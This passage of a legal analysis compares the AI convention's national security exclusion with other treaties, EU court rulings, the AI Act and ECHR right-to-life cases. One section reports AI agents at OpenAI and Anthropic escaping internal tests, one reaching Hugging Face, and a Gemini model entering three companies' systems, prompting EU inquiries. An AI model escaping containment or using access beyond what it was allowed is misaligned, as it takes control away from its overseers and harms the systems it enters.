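Most human rights treaties apply to national security. Like the ECHR, they let a government restrict some rights to protect it, or suspend them in an emergency, but the government must justify doing so. The treaties on torture and enforced disappearance allow no security justification. The AI convention's exclusion closely resembles an opt-out in the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, which a later version of the treaty abolishes, and a clause on defence projects in a 1998 environmental treaty. Both provisions require more of a government than Article 3(2) does.

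The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report to the AI convention lists four treaties as examples of human rights law that covers national security: the ECHR, the American Convention on Human Rights and two UN covenants of 1966. The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights adds little here, because it mentions national security only as a reason for restricting trade unions. The covenant on civil and political rights and the American Convention are much more useful.

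### Restricting a right

The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or ICCPR, is the UN's main treaty on rights such as free speech, free assembly and a fair trial. Articles 19, 21 and 22 let a government restrict expression, peaceful assembly and association for reasons that include national security. The restriction must be necessary and have a basis in law. Some articles set narrower rules. For example, judges may close a trial to the press for security reasons, but they must still publish the judgment in most criminal cases.

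The covenant's article on privacy, by contrast, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference without listing acceptable reasons for it. If an intelligence agency used an AI model to search private messages, its government could cite national security to show that the search was not arbitrary, but the search would still need a legal basis.

Neither the ICCPR nor the AI convention defines national security. Experts who met in Sicily in 1984 tried to fill the gap in the ICCPR. The American Association for the International Commission of Jurists' *Siracusa Principles* begins with a complaint that governments often used threats to national security as a pretext for repression. Under the principles, a government may restrict rights for national security only to protect the nation's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force. A protest camp outside an arms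 factory would not qualify. The principles are not binding, but critics can use them to judge a government's claim.

A complaint from South Korea shows how the limitation clause works. A court convicted the artist Hak-Chul Shin under the National Security Law for a painting of rice farming that prosecutors saw as favourable to North Korea. In 2000 the UN Human Rights Committee, the 18 experts who monitor the ICCPR, asked the government not to destroy the painting while they considered his complaint. In 2004 they found that South Korea had violated his freedom of expression, because the government had not explained specifically what threat the painting posed or why his conviction was necessary.

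The Organization of American States' *American Convention on Human Rights*, adopted in 1969, is stricter about limits on speech. Under Article 13, a government may punish people for publishing something that harms national security, but it may not censor them beforehand. The only exception is for controlling children's access to public entertainment. This protects a newspaper that wants to expose a secret surveillance programme. It could also prevent a government from stopping someone who is about to post instructions for making a virus deadlier, when punishment after publication would come too late.

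### Suspending rights in an emergency

Most of the main human rights treaties also allow derogation, as Media Defence's *The Derogation Process under International and Regional Human Rights Treaties* explains. Like the ECHR, Article 4 of the ICCPR allows only strictly necessary measures, and only when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but it also requires the government to proclaim the emergency officially. The government must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and notify them again when the suspension ends.

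Uruguay tested these rules in the 1970s. Its military-backed government banned former candidates of Marxist and allied parties from politics for 15 years and took away their right to vote. Five of them complained to the UN committee in 1978.

The government replied that it had derogated from the covenant, but its notice to the UN contained no facts. In the notice, the government described the emergency as "a matter of universal knowledge" and promised details in a later report, which had not arrived when the committee decided the case.

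In *Jorge Landinelli Silva v. Uruguay* (1981), the UN Human Rights Committee accepted that a state has a sovereign right to declare an emergency. But it held that a government cannot escape its obligations by "merely invoking" exceptional circumstances, and must describe the relevant facts in enough detail for the committee to assess them. Even if Uruguay faced an emergency, it had not shown why it needed to silence every former candidate for 15 years, including those who had only acted peacefully.

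The committee could not make Uruguay comply, and the regime stayed in power until 1985. Still, Uruguay was expected to give notice, and the notice it sent was too vague to justify a derogation. The AI convention requires no notice from a government that relies on Article 3(2).

Article 27 of the American Convention is easier to trigger than Article 4 of the ICCPR. It covers any emergency that threatens a state's "independence or security", which need not endanger the life of the nation. Its other conditions are tighter. A government must announce an end date as well as its reasons, and the list of rights it may not suspend is longer. That list includes the right to take part in government, so Uruguay's ban would have failed under the American Convention even in a real emergency. (Uruguay did not join until 1985.)

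A government also may not suspend the court procedures that protect the rights on the list. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 1987 that these procedures include habeas corpus, which lets a detainee ask a judge to review the detention.

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, adopted in 1981, has no derogation clause. In a 1995 case against Chad, the commission that monitors the Charter concluded that even a civil war did not excuse violations.

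The African Charter has no derogation clause, but it may not be stricter in practice than the treaties that have one. Several of its articles allow ordinary laws to restrict rights, and Article 27 requires people to exercise their rights with due regard to "collective security". A government that can restrict rights in normal times has less need to suspend them, and it avoids the public announcement that a derogation would require.

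### State secrets and the murder of Myrna Mack

Myrna Mack Chang was a Guatemalan anthropologist who studied communities displaced by the country's civil war. In September 1990 a member of the Presidential General Staff, a military body that served the president, stabbed her to death. Prosecutors and judges investigating who had ordered the killing asked the defence ministry for documents about how the General Staff worked.

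The ministry claimed that some documents were official secrets. A witness told the court that she had repeatedly requested eight documents. The ministry replied variously that it had burned them, that it had already handed them over, or that the file did not exist. It also sent prosecutors a personnel record altered to show that the killer had not been on active duty. The ministry still refused to produce documents even though Guatemalan law protected real secrets by letting a judge examine a document in private and decide whether the case needed it.

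The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in *Myrna Mack Chang v. Guatemala* (2003) that a government may not cite secrecy or national security to withhold information from authorities investigating human rights violations, and that Guatemala had obstructed justice by doing so. The court also adopted an argument from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which had brought the case, that a body whose own members are under suspicion cannot have the final word on what is secret.

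Citing the Strasbourg court, the judges left national courts to decide which documents were secret and asked whether the national procedure had been fair. The ruling rests on the rights to a fair trial and to judicial protection, so it does not interpret the American Convention's security clauses. But it answers the question of who may check a government's claim, which every security clause raises.

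The case also shows the limits of such a ruling. The ruling came thirteen years after the murder. By then someone had killed a police investigator who had linked the crime to the General Staff, and threats had driven a judge and several witnesses into exile.

The court has since applied the American Convention directly to an intelligence service. In a 2023 judgment against Colombia, it condemned decades of spying on a group of human rights lawyers. It required clear legal limits on intelligence work and gave the lawyers a right of access to the files about them, with narrow exceptions.

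### No exceptions for torture or disappearance

Article 2(2) of the UN Convention against Torture (1984) provides that "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever", expressly including war and public emergencies, can justify torture. Article 1 of the UN's 2006 convention on enforced disappearance uses almost the same words. An enforced disappearance occurs when state agents, or people acting with the state's support, take someone away and then deny it or hide what happened to them. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 20 (1992) confirms that the ICCPR's ban on torture allows neither limitation nor derogation.

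In December 2001 Sweden expelled Ahmed Agiza, an Egyptian asylum seeker it considered a security threat, after Egypt promised to treat him properly. In 2005 the UN Committee against Torture held that Sweden had violated the Convention against Torture, because it had no way to enforce Egypt's promise and should have known that Agiza faced a real risk of torture. Like the Strasbourg judges in *Chahal*, the committee did not weigh that risk against any threat he might pose.

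These rules apply whatever technology a state uses. A security service that used an AI model to plan a torture session would break them even if its government had excluded all the service's work from the AI convention. But the rules forbid particular acts and do not require anyone to test a model or keep it secure.

### Delaying an inspection

Under two treaties, inspectors visit prisons, police stations and military detention centres to prevent torture. Governments worried that a visit might come at a bad time for national defence, so the negotiators let them ask for a delay but did not exempt the sites from inspection.

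Article 9 of the European torture-prevention convention (1987) allows a government, in exceptional circumstances, to object to the time or place of a visit. National defence is one of five permitted grounds, and an ongoing urgent interrogation about a serious crime is another. The government must then immediately begin talks with the inspectors about how they can do their work. It might, for example, move a prisoner out of a secret base to meet them elsewhere. Until the visit takes place, it must keep the inspectors informed about anyone they wanted to see.

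The UN's 2002 protocol to the Convention against Torture has a stricter version. Under Article 14(2), a state may object to a visit only for "urgent and compelling" reasons that concern a particular place and temporarily prevent the visit. A declared state of emergency is not enough by itself.

Inspectors still depend on the state to let them in. In May 2016 the UN inspectors suspended a visit to Ukraine because the authorities had denied them access to places where they suspected the security service was holding people. They announced the reason publicly, returned in September and completed the visit. If the treaty had excluded the security service, they would have had no right to ask for access, and the refusal would not have drawn public attention.

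### Personal data

The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, Convention 108, gave governments two ways to protect security work. One was Article 9, a limitation clause that allowed exceptions to the main rules where a law provided for them and they were necessary in a democratic society to protect state security.

Article 3 went further and let a government declare that it would not apply the treaty to certain categories of data files. Russia, for example, used it to exclude data classified as state secrets. Such exclusions closely resembled the one in the AI convention, but they were public because the government had to deposit a list of the categories. A state that excluded a category also could not demand that other parties apply the treaty to that category.

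The Council of Europe's *Convention 108 Plus* (2018), the modernised version of the treaty, abolishes these declarations. Article 11 lets a party make exceptions for national security and defence, but only from listed provisions. Each exception must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. A party may exempt data processing for these purposes from review by the committee that evaluates how parties apply the treaty, and may limit its data protection authority's powers over that processing. But the processing must remain subject to "independent and effective review and supervision" under national law.

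The permitted exceptions do not cover Article 10, which requires an organisation to examine, before using personal data, how that use is likely to affect people's rights. A party may adapt this duty to the risk, but may not exempt its security services from it. If an intelligence agency wanted to feed the travel records of a million people into an AI model, it would first have to consider how this could affect them. The AI convention has a similar duty to assess risks, but lets the agency's government ignore it.

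Britain already has rules of this kind for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. A separate part of its Data Protection Act 2018, based on the modernised treaty, requires them to consider the effects of new data processing. The act also allows large exemptions. A minister can certify that national security requires one, but anyone directly affected by the certificate can challenge it before a tribunal. Britain's experience suggests that a government can impose assessment duties on intelligence agencies without abolishing secrecy.

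The new version, usually called Convention 108+, was not yet in force in May 2026. It needs 38 ratifications, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026), and Moldova's, on 15 May, was the 34th. Until it takes effect, the older treaty and its opt-out remain.

Even if it were in force, the treaty would do little about some of the most dangerous models. It protects personal data, and a defence laboratory could train a pathogen-design model on genetic sequences and chemistry papers that contain almost none.

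### Defence projects and the environment

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people in Europe and Central Asia the right to obtain environmental information, to take part in environmental decisions and to seek a review if officials ignore either right. Article 6 requires governments to consult the public before they permit projects such as chemical plants and large power stations.

Article 6(1)(c) of the Aarhus Convention is the clause most like the AI convention's exclusion. It lets a government decide not to apply Article 6 to a project that serves national defence if the government "deems" that consultation would harm that purpose (text reproduced in Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026, *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*). The word "deems" makes the test of harm self-judging, so on that point the clause gives governments more latitude than the AI convention does.

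In other respects it is much narrower. National law must provide for the exemption, and the government must decide case by case whether to use it. The exemption covers only defence and removes only the duties in Article 6.

Suppose a defence ministry wants a gas power station for a new data centre where it will train AI models. The government could skip the public consultation if it believed that publishing the plans would help an enemy. But it would have to decide this for the specific power station, and could not exempt the whole ministry. People living nearby could still ask what the station would emit. The government could refuse on defence grounds, but they could challenge the refusal.

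The Aarhus Convention's compliance committee hears complaints from members of the public. Schneider and Andrusevych consider its findings binding once the parties have endorsed them. Their collection of findings from 2004 to 2025 has headings for the other two parts of Article 6(1) but none for the defence clause. They included only findings with new legal interpretations, so people may have complained about defence projects without the committee saying anything new, but more likely the clause has caused little argument.

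### How unusual is the AI convention's clause?

The table compares what each clause requires.

| Treaty | Clause | Kind | Who reviews its use | What a state must do to invoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR | Articles 19, 21, 22 | Limitation | UN Human Rights Committee | Show a law and a specific need |
| ICCPR | Article 4 | Derogation | UN Human Rights Committee | Proclaim an emergency; notify the other parties with reasons |
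| American Convention | Article 13 | Limitation | Inter-American Commission and Court | Show a law and a need; no prior censorship |
| American Convention | Article 27 | Derogation | Inter-American Commission and Court | Notify with reasons and an end date |
| African Charter | Article 27 and others | Limitation; no derogation | African Commission, and African Court where accepted | Show that a legitimate law allows the restriction |
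| Convention against Torture | Article 2(2) | No exception | UN Committee against Torture | Cannot invoke security |
| Enforced disappearance convention | Article 1(2) | No exception | UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances | Cannot invoke security |
| European torture-prevention convention | Article 9 | Delay | Inspectors, through talks | Object on a listed ground; agree on arrangements |
| UN torture protocol | Article 14(2) | Delay | UN inspectors | Give urgent reasons tied to one place |
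| Convention 108 | Article 3 | Exclusion | No treaty body | Deposit a public list of excluded data |
| Convention 108+ | Article 11 | Limitation | Independent national body | Pass a law; show need and proportion |
| Aarhus Convention | Article 6(1)(c) | Exclusion from one article | Compliance committee | Decide case by case under national law |
| AI convention | Article 3(2) | Exclusion | Nobody with power to decide | Nothing beyond the disputed proviso |

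Among these treaties, only the AI convention lets a government exclude all its national security activities without announcing the exclusion, giving a reason or deciding case by case. CINGO was therefore right to tell the negotiators that human rights treaties normally treat national security as a ground for restrictions. But Convention 108 had allowed something similar since the 1980s, and the Council of Europe decided to end this only six years before it adopted the AI convention.

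### Is the comparison fair?

A defender of the exclusion could object that most of these treaties create rights, but the AI convention does not. Courts use a limitation clause to decide when the state may interfere with someone's freedom of speech. It is less clear what limiting a duty to document an AI system would mean.

This is a good reason not to compare the AI convention with the torture ban. But Convention 108+, the Aarhus Convention and the two inspection treaties, like the AI convention, consist largely of procedures, such as assessments, consultations and visits. Their negotiators had to decide which procedures could apply to secret work, and they agreed on restrictions narrower than a complete exclusion.

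A defender of the exclusion would do better to compare it with trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war and other emergencies in international relations. By that standard, the AI convention's exclusion looks fairly ordinary. But when Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on goods in transit, a World Trade Organization panel decided in 2019 that it could check whether such an emergency existed. It found that one did, and Russia won. The AI convention is also framed as a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so human rights treaties are the fairer standard.

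The other treaties are weaker for the countries that matter most in AI than the comparison may suggest. The United States has ratified the ICCPR and the Convention against Torture, but it does not let individuals complain to the UN committees about violations of either. It has also long maintained that the ICCPR does not apply to its actions outside its own territory, which would exclude much foreign intelligence work. It has not ratified the American Convention or the other treaties in the table. China has signed but not ratified the ICCPR. By contrast, the five Latin American countries that helped negotiate the AI convention and had joined the American Convention (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay) have all accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court.

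A limitation clause in the AI convention would have had the same problem, because no court or committee could have ruled on whether a restriction was necessary, but it would still have obliged governments to have reasons for their restrictions. A duty to notify the other parties would have been useful even without a court, because those parties could at least have seen which governments were using the exclusion and asked them why.

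## What happened when EU law excluded national security?

EU law leaves national security to the member states, but the EU Court of Justice has read that exclusion narrowly. In October 2020 it ruled that a government must follow EU law when it orders phone companies to store or hand over their customers' data, even if it wants the data only for its intelligence services. Governments have since tried to write exclusions that are harder for the court to read narrowly. The exclusion in the EU's AI Act applies regardless of who carries out the activity. The looser exclusion in the AI convention does too, which makes the 2020 reasoning hard to apply to it.

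### An exclusion and a limitation clause in the same law

The EU has only the powers that its members have given it. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, one of its two main treaties, provides that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". A government can take this to mean that EU law does not apply to anything involving national security. A narrower reading is that the EU may not take over the job of protecting a country, but governments doing that job must still obey EU rules on other subjects, such as telecoms.

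The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and its preamble gives national security as an example. The e-Privacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of calls and messages, does not apply to activities concerning defence or state security. But Article 15 of the directive lets governments restrict that confidentiality for national security where necessary and proportionate. If the exclusion covered everything a government did for security, the mention of national security in Article 15 would be redundant.

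### The 2020 judgments

The court decided two sets of cases on 6 October 2020. The campaign group Privacy International had challenged a British power to make telecoms companies pass bulk data about their customers' communications to the intelligence agencies. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and others had challenged French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data about everyone.

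Several governments argued that the directive did not apply because these laws protected national security, which Article 4(2) leaves to them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), the judges held that a law requiring companies to store data, or forward it to intelligence agencies, falls within the directive. Storing and forwarding data remain activities of the company, which the directive regulates, even when a government requires them for national security.

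The judges accepted, however, that the directive does not apply if an agency taps a cable itself and requires nothing of the company. People then have to rely on national law and the ECHR.

The court then ruled that governments may not order companies to hand everyone's data to the intelligence agencies, or to store it all as a precaution. But it made a large exception for storage. A country facing a serious threat to its national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" may order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited period, and may extend the period if the threat persists. A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to check that the threat exists. During such a threat, a government may also have software analyse every user's traffic and location data.

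The governments lost the argument about scope but kept much of what they wanted. Those gains depended on facts that a judge could now examine.

### What governments did next

France's government asked its highest administrative court to find that the EU Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. The Council of State's *Connection data* (2021) reports that the judges refused to consider whether it had. But they found that the threat to France justified storing everyone's data, so the storage continued. They ordered the government to reassess the threat regularly and gave it six months to require proper independent clearance for the intelligence services' use of the data. France already had a commission that reviewed requests, but its opinions did not bind the prime minister.

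The exception has since become routine in France. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites the scholar L. M. Landerer, who accuses France of "creatively exploiting" it. The public prosecutor has affirmed a threat continuously since 1994. The French courts consider this legitimate, but experts disagree about whether it complies with EU law.

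Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down several parts of the Belgian law, and the country adopted a replacement in 2022, which is now before the EU judges. Britain had already left the EU when the EU court ruled, and EU law stopped applying there at the end of 2020.

Governments also tried to change the wording on which they had lost in court. Four months after the judgments, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) set out their position on a law to replace the e-Privacy Directive. Their version would have excluded national security and defence measures, whether a public authority carried them out or a private company did so at an authority's request. This would have removed the distinction the court had relied on. The same text was also meant to write the court's rules on data storage into law, according to Agence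 Europe's *EU Council gives green light to draft regulation*. The exclusion became a major point of disagreement in the negotiations, and the Commission eventually withdrew the whole proposal.

Most governments still want national security to stay outside EU law. González Vidal and Mildebrath (2026) report in *Towards new EU data retention rules* that the 15 member states that answered a 2025 survey agreed on this. The Commission had planned to propose a new law on data storage by mid-2026, but at least one influential government had reservations.

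A wider exclusion might achieve less than its supporters hope, because the Strasbourg court could still review the surveillance under the ECHR. Mildebrath and González Vidal suggest that the EU Court of Justice might also be able to review a surveillance law if it restricted companies' freedom to trade across borders.

### Has the court held the line?

In a 2024 case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the scope of EU law's national security exclusion. An Austrian parliamentary committee had published the full name of a police officer who gave evidence to its inquiry into a state security agency. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court asked whether the GDPR applied, since the inquiry concerned national security. The Court of Justice answered that investigating a security agency is not in itself a national security activity. A government would have had a better argument under the AI convention,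 which excludes activities "related to" protecting national security.

The court was strict at first about what governments may do within that scope, then became more flexible. In April 2022 it ruled on a challenge by Graham Dwyer, whom an Irish court had convicted of murder partly on phone records. It again rejected storing everyone's data to fight serious crime, as Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms prohibition of general and indiscriminate retention* reported. It also held that police may not access data that companies store because of a threat to national security. France's Council of State had approved very similar access a year earlier.

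The Court of Justice of the European Union loosened its restrictions in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), a case about a French scheme for catching people who share pirated films and music. The Court allowed companies to store everyone's IP addresses, which identify internet connections, even to fight minor offences. Companies must keep a watertight separation between these addresses and other data, so that nobody can use the addresses to reconstruct a person's private life.

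In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court, proposed extending this approach to all traffic and location data. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he still found Belgium's replacement law incompatible with EU law because it did not require the separation and let companies decide in some circumstances which data to keep and for how long. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

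The record is mixed but better than it would have been under an exclusion. Governments have had to identify a threat, set time limits and accept outside review. These requirements may change little when national judges accept the threat every time, as they have in France.

### The AI Act's exclusion

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold, supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3)). Apparently in response to the 2020 judgments, the drafters applied this exclusion "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so a government does not lose it by hiring a company.

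The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Recital 24, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, explains what happens when a system has more than one use:

- If a company sells a system for analysing images to both the army and the police, it must make the system comply with the Act. The army's own use of it stays outside.
- If an intelligence agency lends its system to detectives investigating burglaries, the detectives' use falls under the Act, and the police must ensure that the system complies.
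- If the agency buys an ordinary civilian system and uses it for spying, that use is outside the Act.

A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Here the article supports the recital, because a system that also has a civilian purpose is not exclusively for security. The AI convention's rule on dual-use systems has weaker support because it appears only in the commentary.

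Before the Act was adopted, *Europe's Approach to AI regulation*, by Müller and Vieth-Ditlmann of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticised both texts for letting everything governments do with AI in the name of national security "fly under the radar". Their criticism is right about the agencies themselves but too broad for their suppliers, which must follow the Act whenever they sell the same product for civilian use.

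### Does the exclusion cover frontier models?

The Act treats a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, separately from the AI systems that people build with it. The exclusion for security uses mentions only systems, but the exemption for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters could have added models to the security exclusion too.

A company that sells a frontier model to the public must therefore meet the Act's duties for models, even if intelligence agencies are among its customers. An agency that trains a model and keeps it for itself probably has no such duties, because they apply to providers that put models on the EU market.

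It is less clear whether the duties apply when a company trains a model for one defence ministry and sells it to nobody else. On a literal reading they do, as long as the sale counts as putting the model on the market. But Article 2(3) also says the Act must not affect member states' powers over national security, whichever "type of entity" they entrust with the work, and the ministry could argue that letting EU officials inspect its model would affect those powers. The ministry has the better argument, because Article 4(2) of the treaty ranks above the Act, but no court has decided the question.

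### What the Act requires of frontier developers

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will, and may try to show that the model is not capable enough to belong in the group. The Commission can also add a model to the group, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

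Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

The Act's preamble names the risks legislators had in mind, including cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The AI convention has no comparable list.

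The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes its powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedural rules that followed eight days later. They cover how developers must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission appoints outside experts, and how a company can answer the case against it.

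### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The first known test of these powers concerns the AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the panel of scientists held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

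On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. By 6 December the Commission had not announced any. A spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Google has also disclosed that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), but the reports about planned investigations do not name Google.

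The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model or system reaches the market. Some lawyers think this protects the companies because the escapes happened during internal tests.

The Commission could argue that the agents reached real computers, and that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". That argument is fairly weak, because the Act defines such testing as something a developer plans in order to collect data, and neither company meant its agents to leave the test. The Commission could also point out that the exemption ends at release, so it should not protect a test of a model already on sale.

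People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports this, because it covers risks from a model's development. But it applies only to models the Act covers. OpenAI's main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model it never intended to release, so the company has a strong defence if the Commission relies on that model alone. The Commission would do better to argue that the companies' safety practices also put their released models at risk.

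None of these arguments concerns national security. Lawyers have studied the EU's security exclusion for years, yet the first serious dispute about the EU's rules for frontier models is over research. The AI convention would probably face the same dispute, although its exception for dangerous tests is wider than the Act's.

### How the EU will apply the AI convention

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) provides that the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other existing EU laws. The Commission reasoned that the Act already covers the convention's subjects in more detail, and that both the Act and the convention leave out security, military and research activities.

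The convention's national security exclusion is broader than the Act's. The Commission described both as covering activities "exclusively" related to national security, but the convention requires only that an activity be "related to" it. A company that sells the same system to intelligence agencies and to banks is plainly covered by the Act, whereas under the convention a government could at least try to exclude some of the company's work. The difference causes no legal conflict, because parties may do more than the convention requires.

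Even if the negotiators had deleted Articles 3(2) and 3(4), the EU's ratification would not have brought French or German spy agencies under the convention. The Commission argued that only the EU, and not its 27 member states, should become a party, because the convention overlaps so much with EU law. When the EU ratified, it limited its commitment to matters within its own powers, in a declaration that the Council of Europe registered. Those powers do not include running intelligence services or armies, so France and Germany would have had to join as well for the convention to cover their agencies.

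They might still do so for another reason. The Commission wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If the other parties refuse, it plans to propose that the member states join too. It expects them to follow a common EU line on most subjects, but national security is their own responsibility.

### Would the 2020 reasoning work for the convention?

Suppose the government of an EU country orders AI companies to store every conversation with their chatbots so that its intelligence service can search them for terrorists. Under the 2020 reasoning, data protection law would probably apply to this order, because the companies do the storing. The AI Act's security exclusion would not change that, since the Act leaves the EU's data laws in place.

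The same order may well fall outside the AI convention. An older case shows why. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States required European airlines to hand over passenger data. In 2006 the EU Court of Justice held that these transfers fell outside the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, the predecessor of the GDPR, because they served public security, even though the airlines were private companies.

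In 2020 the governments relied on that ruling. The court replied that the 1995 directive had excluded all data processing for state security, whoever did it, and that the e-Privacy Directive was different because it regulated telecoms companies. The outcome depended heavily on how the legislators worded each exclusion. The AI convention resembles the 1995 directive, the law on which governments won.

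| Law | What it excludes | Does it matter who acts? | Who can settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 Data Protection Directive | Data processing "concerning" state security | No | EU Court of Justice |
| e-Privacy Directive | State activities concerning security | Yes; duties on telecoms companies stay inside | EU Court of Justice |
| Governments' 2021 draft | National security measures and operations | No | Never became law |
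| AI Act | Systems "exclusively" for security | No | EU Court of Justice |
| AI convention | Activities "related to" protecting security | No, according to the commentary | No court of its own |

The convention also lacks a clause like Article 15 of the e-Privacy Directive, which lets governments restrict rights for national security. Because of Article 15, the EU's Court of Justice could reason that the directive must apply to some security measures. The convention's negotiators considered a similar clause and rejected it.

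A narrower argument is more likely to succeed. Under the commentary, the convention's exclusion applies only "if and insofar" as an activity concerns national security. The storage order might fall outside the convention, but the company's ordinary work on its chatbot would not. A government could not exclude all of an AI company's work because it had ordered the company to do one task for its intelligence services.

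The convention provides no court to decide such an argument, though the EU is a partial exception. Treaties that the EU joins become part of EU law, so once the convention is in force, the EU Court of Justice could interpret it in a case referred by a national judge. The court would probably find the AI Act or the GDPR more useful, because their duties are more precise. Its interpretation of the convention would not bind Britain, the United States or any other party outside the EU.

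Even if the 2020 reasoning were carried over in full, it would not cover some of the most dangerous programmes. It covers companies on which a government imposes duties, but not an agency that taps a cable itself. Likewise, it would not cover an agency that used its own staff and computers to train a model to attack power grids.

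## Can the duty to protect life reach a state's dangerous AI programme?

In principle it can, if the state is a party to the ECHR. Article 2 forbids governments to kill people unlawfully and also obliges them to protect people's lives. A defence ministry that trained a model able to design contagious viruses would have to find out how dangerous the model was and keep it contained, even though the AI convention did not apply. But no court has ruled on such a programme, and a case would be much easier to win after a disaster than before one.

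### A tip, a mudslide and buried waste

Maşallah Öneryıldız lived in a slum next to a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. In 1991 experts warned the authorities that methane from the rotting waste could explode, but nobody installed vents. The tip exploded in 1993, and the landslide of refuse killed 39 people, including nine members of Öneryıldız's family, according to Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, a case summary for law students.

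In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. Turkey had argued that the residents built their homes illegally, but the court replied that officials had tolerated the slum for years and, unlike the residents, knew about the methane. A government must regulate dangerous activities, with rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision. When officials know or ought to know that lives are at real and immediate risk, they must also take practical steps to protect them. The duty covers any activity that could endanger life, "whether public or not", according to the summary on InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental law.

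Turkey also lost over its response to the deaths, because its courts had fined two mayors less than ten euros each and then suspended the fines.

The court applied the same duty to a natural disaster in *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008). Mudslides had damaged a dam above the Caucasus town of Tyrnauz in 1999, and a state research institute asked officials to repair it and to post observers who could warn the town, but they did neither. At least eight people died when mudslides struck again in July 2000, and the court ruled against Russia. It accepted that governments should not have to bear an impossible burden. It gives them more latitude over natural hazards than over dangers that people create, so a ministry that built a hazardous AI model could expect stricter review.

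Scientific uncertainty was the main difficulty in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal groups and others had dumped, buried and burned waste on private land in parts of Campania where about 2.9 million people live. Cancer had become more common there, but nobody could prove that the waste had made any particular resident ill.

The court unanimously found a violation of the right to life anyway. Blackstone Chambers, a group of London barristers, describes the court's approach as precautionary. Doubt about the effects on each person did not excuse Italy, because the state's duty included finding out how serious the risk was. The court gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to put measures in place, including a comprehensive strategy, independent monitoring and a website or similar platform to inform the public.

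Experts disagree about how much an AI model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Under this ruling, a government could no longer treat that disagreement as a reason to do nothing. It could still point to an important difference: Italy's waste was already in the ground and the authorities had known about it for years, whereas nobody may yet have misused the model.

### Nuclear tests on Christmas Island

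More than 20,000 British servicemen took part in nuclear tests in Australia and the Pacific between 1952 and 1967. On Christmas Island, officers ordered men to line up in the open, turn away from the explosion and cover their eyes. Only about 1,000 people there, most of them not servicemen, received badges that measured radiation, so nobody knows what dose the others received.

The applicant in *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom* (1998) was the daughter of an air force catering assistant who had been present at four of the tests and helped with the clean-up. She developed leukaemia at about age four. She argued that the government should have measured her father's exposure, warned her parents and monitored her health.

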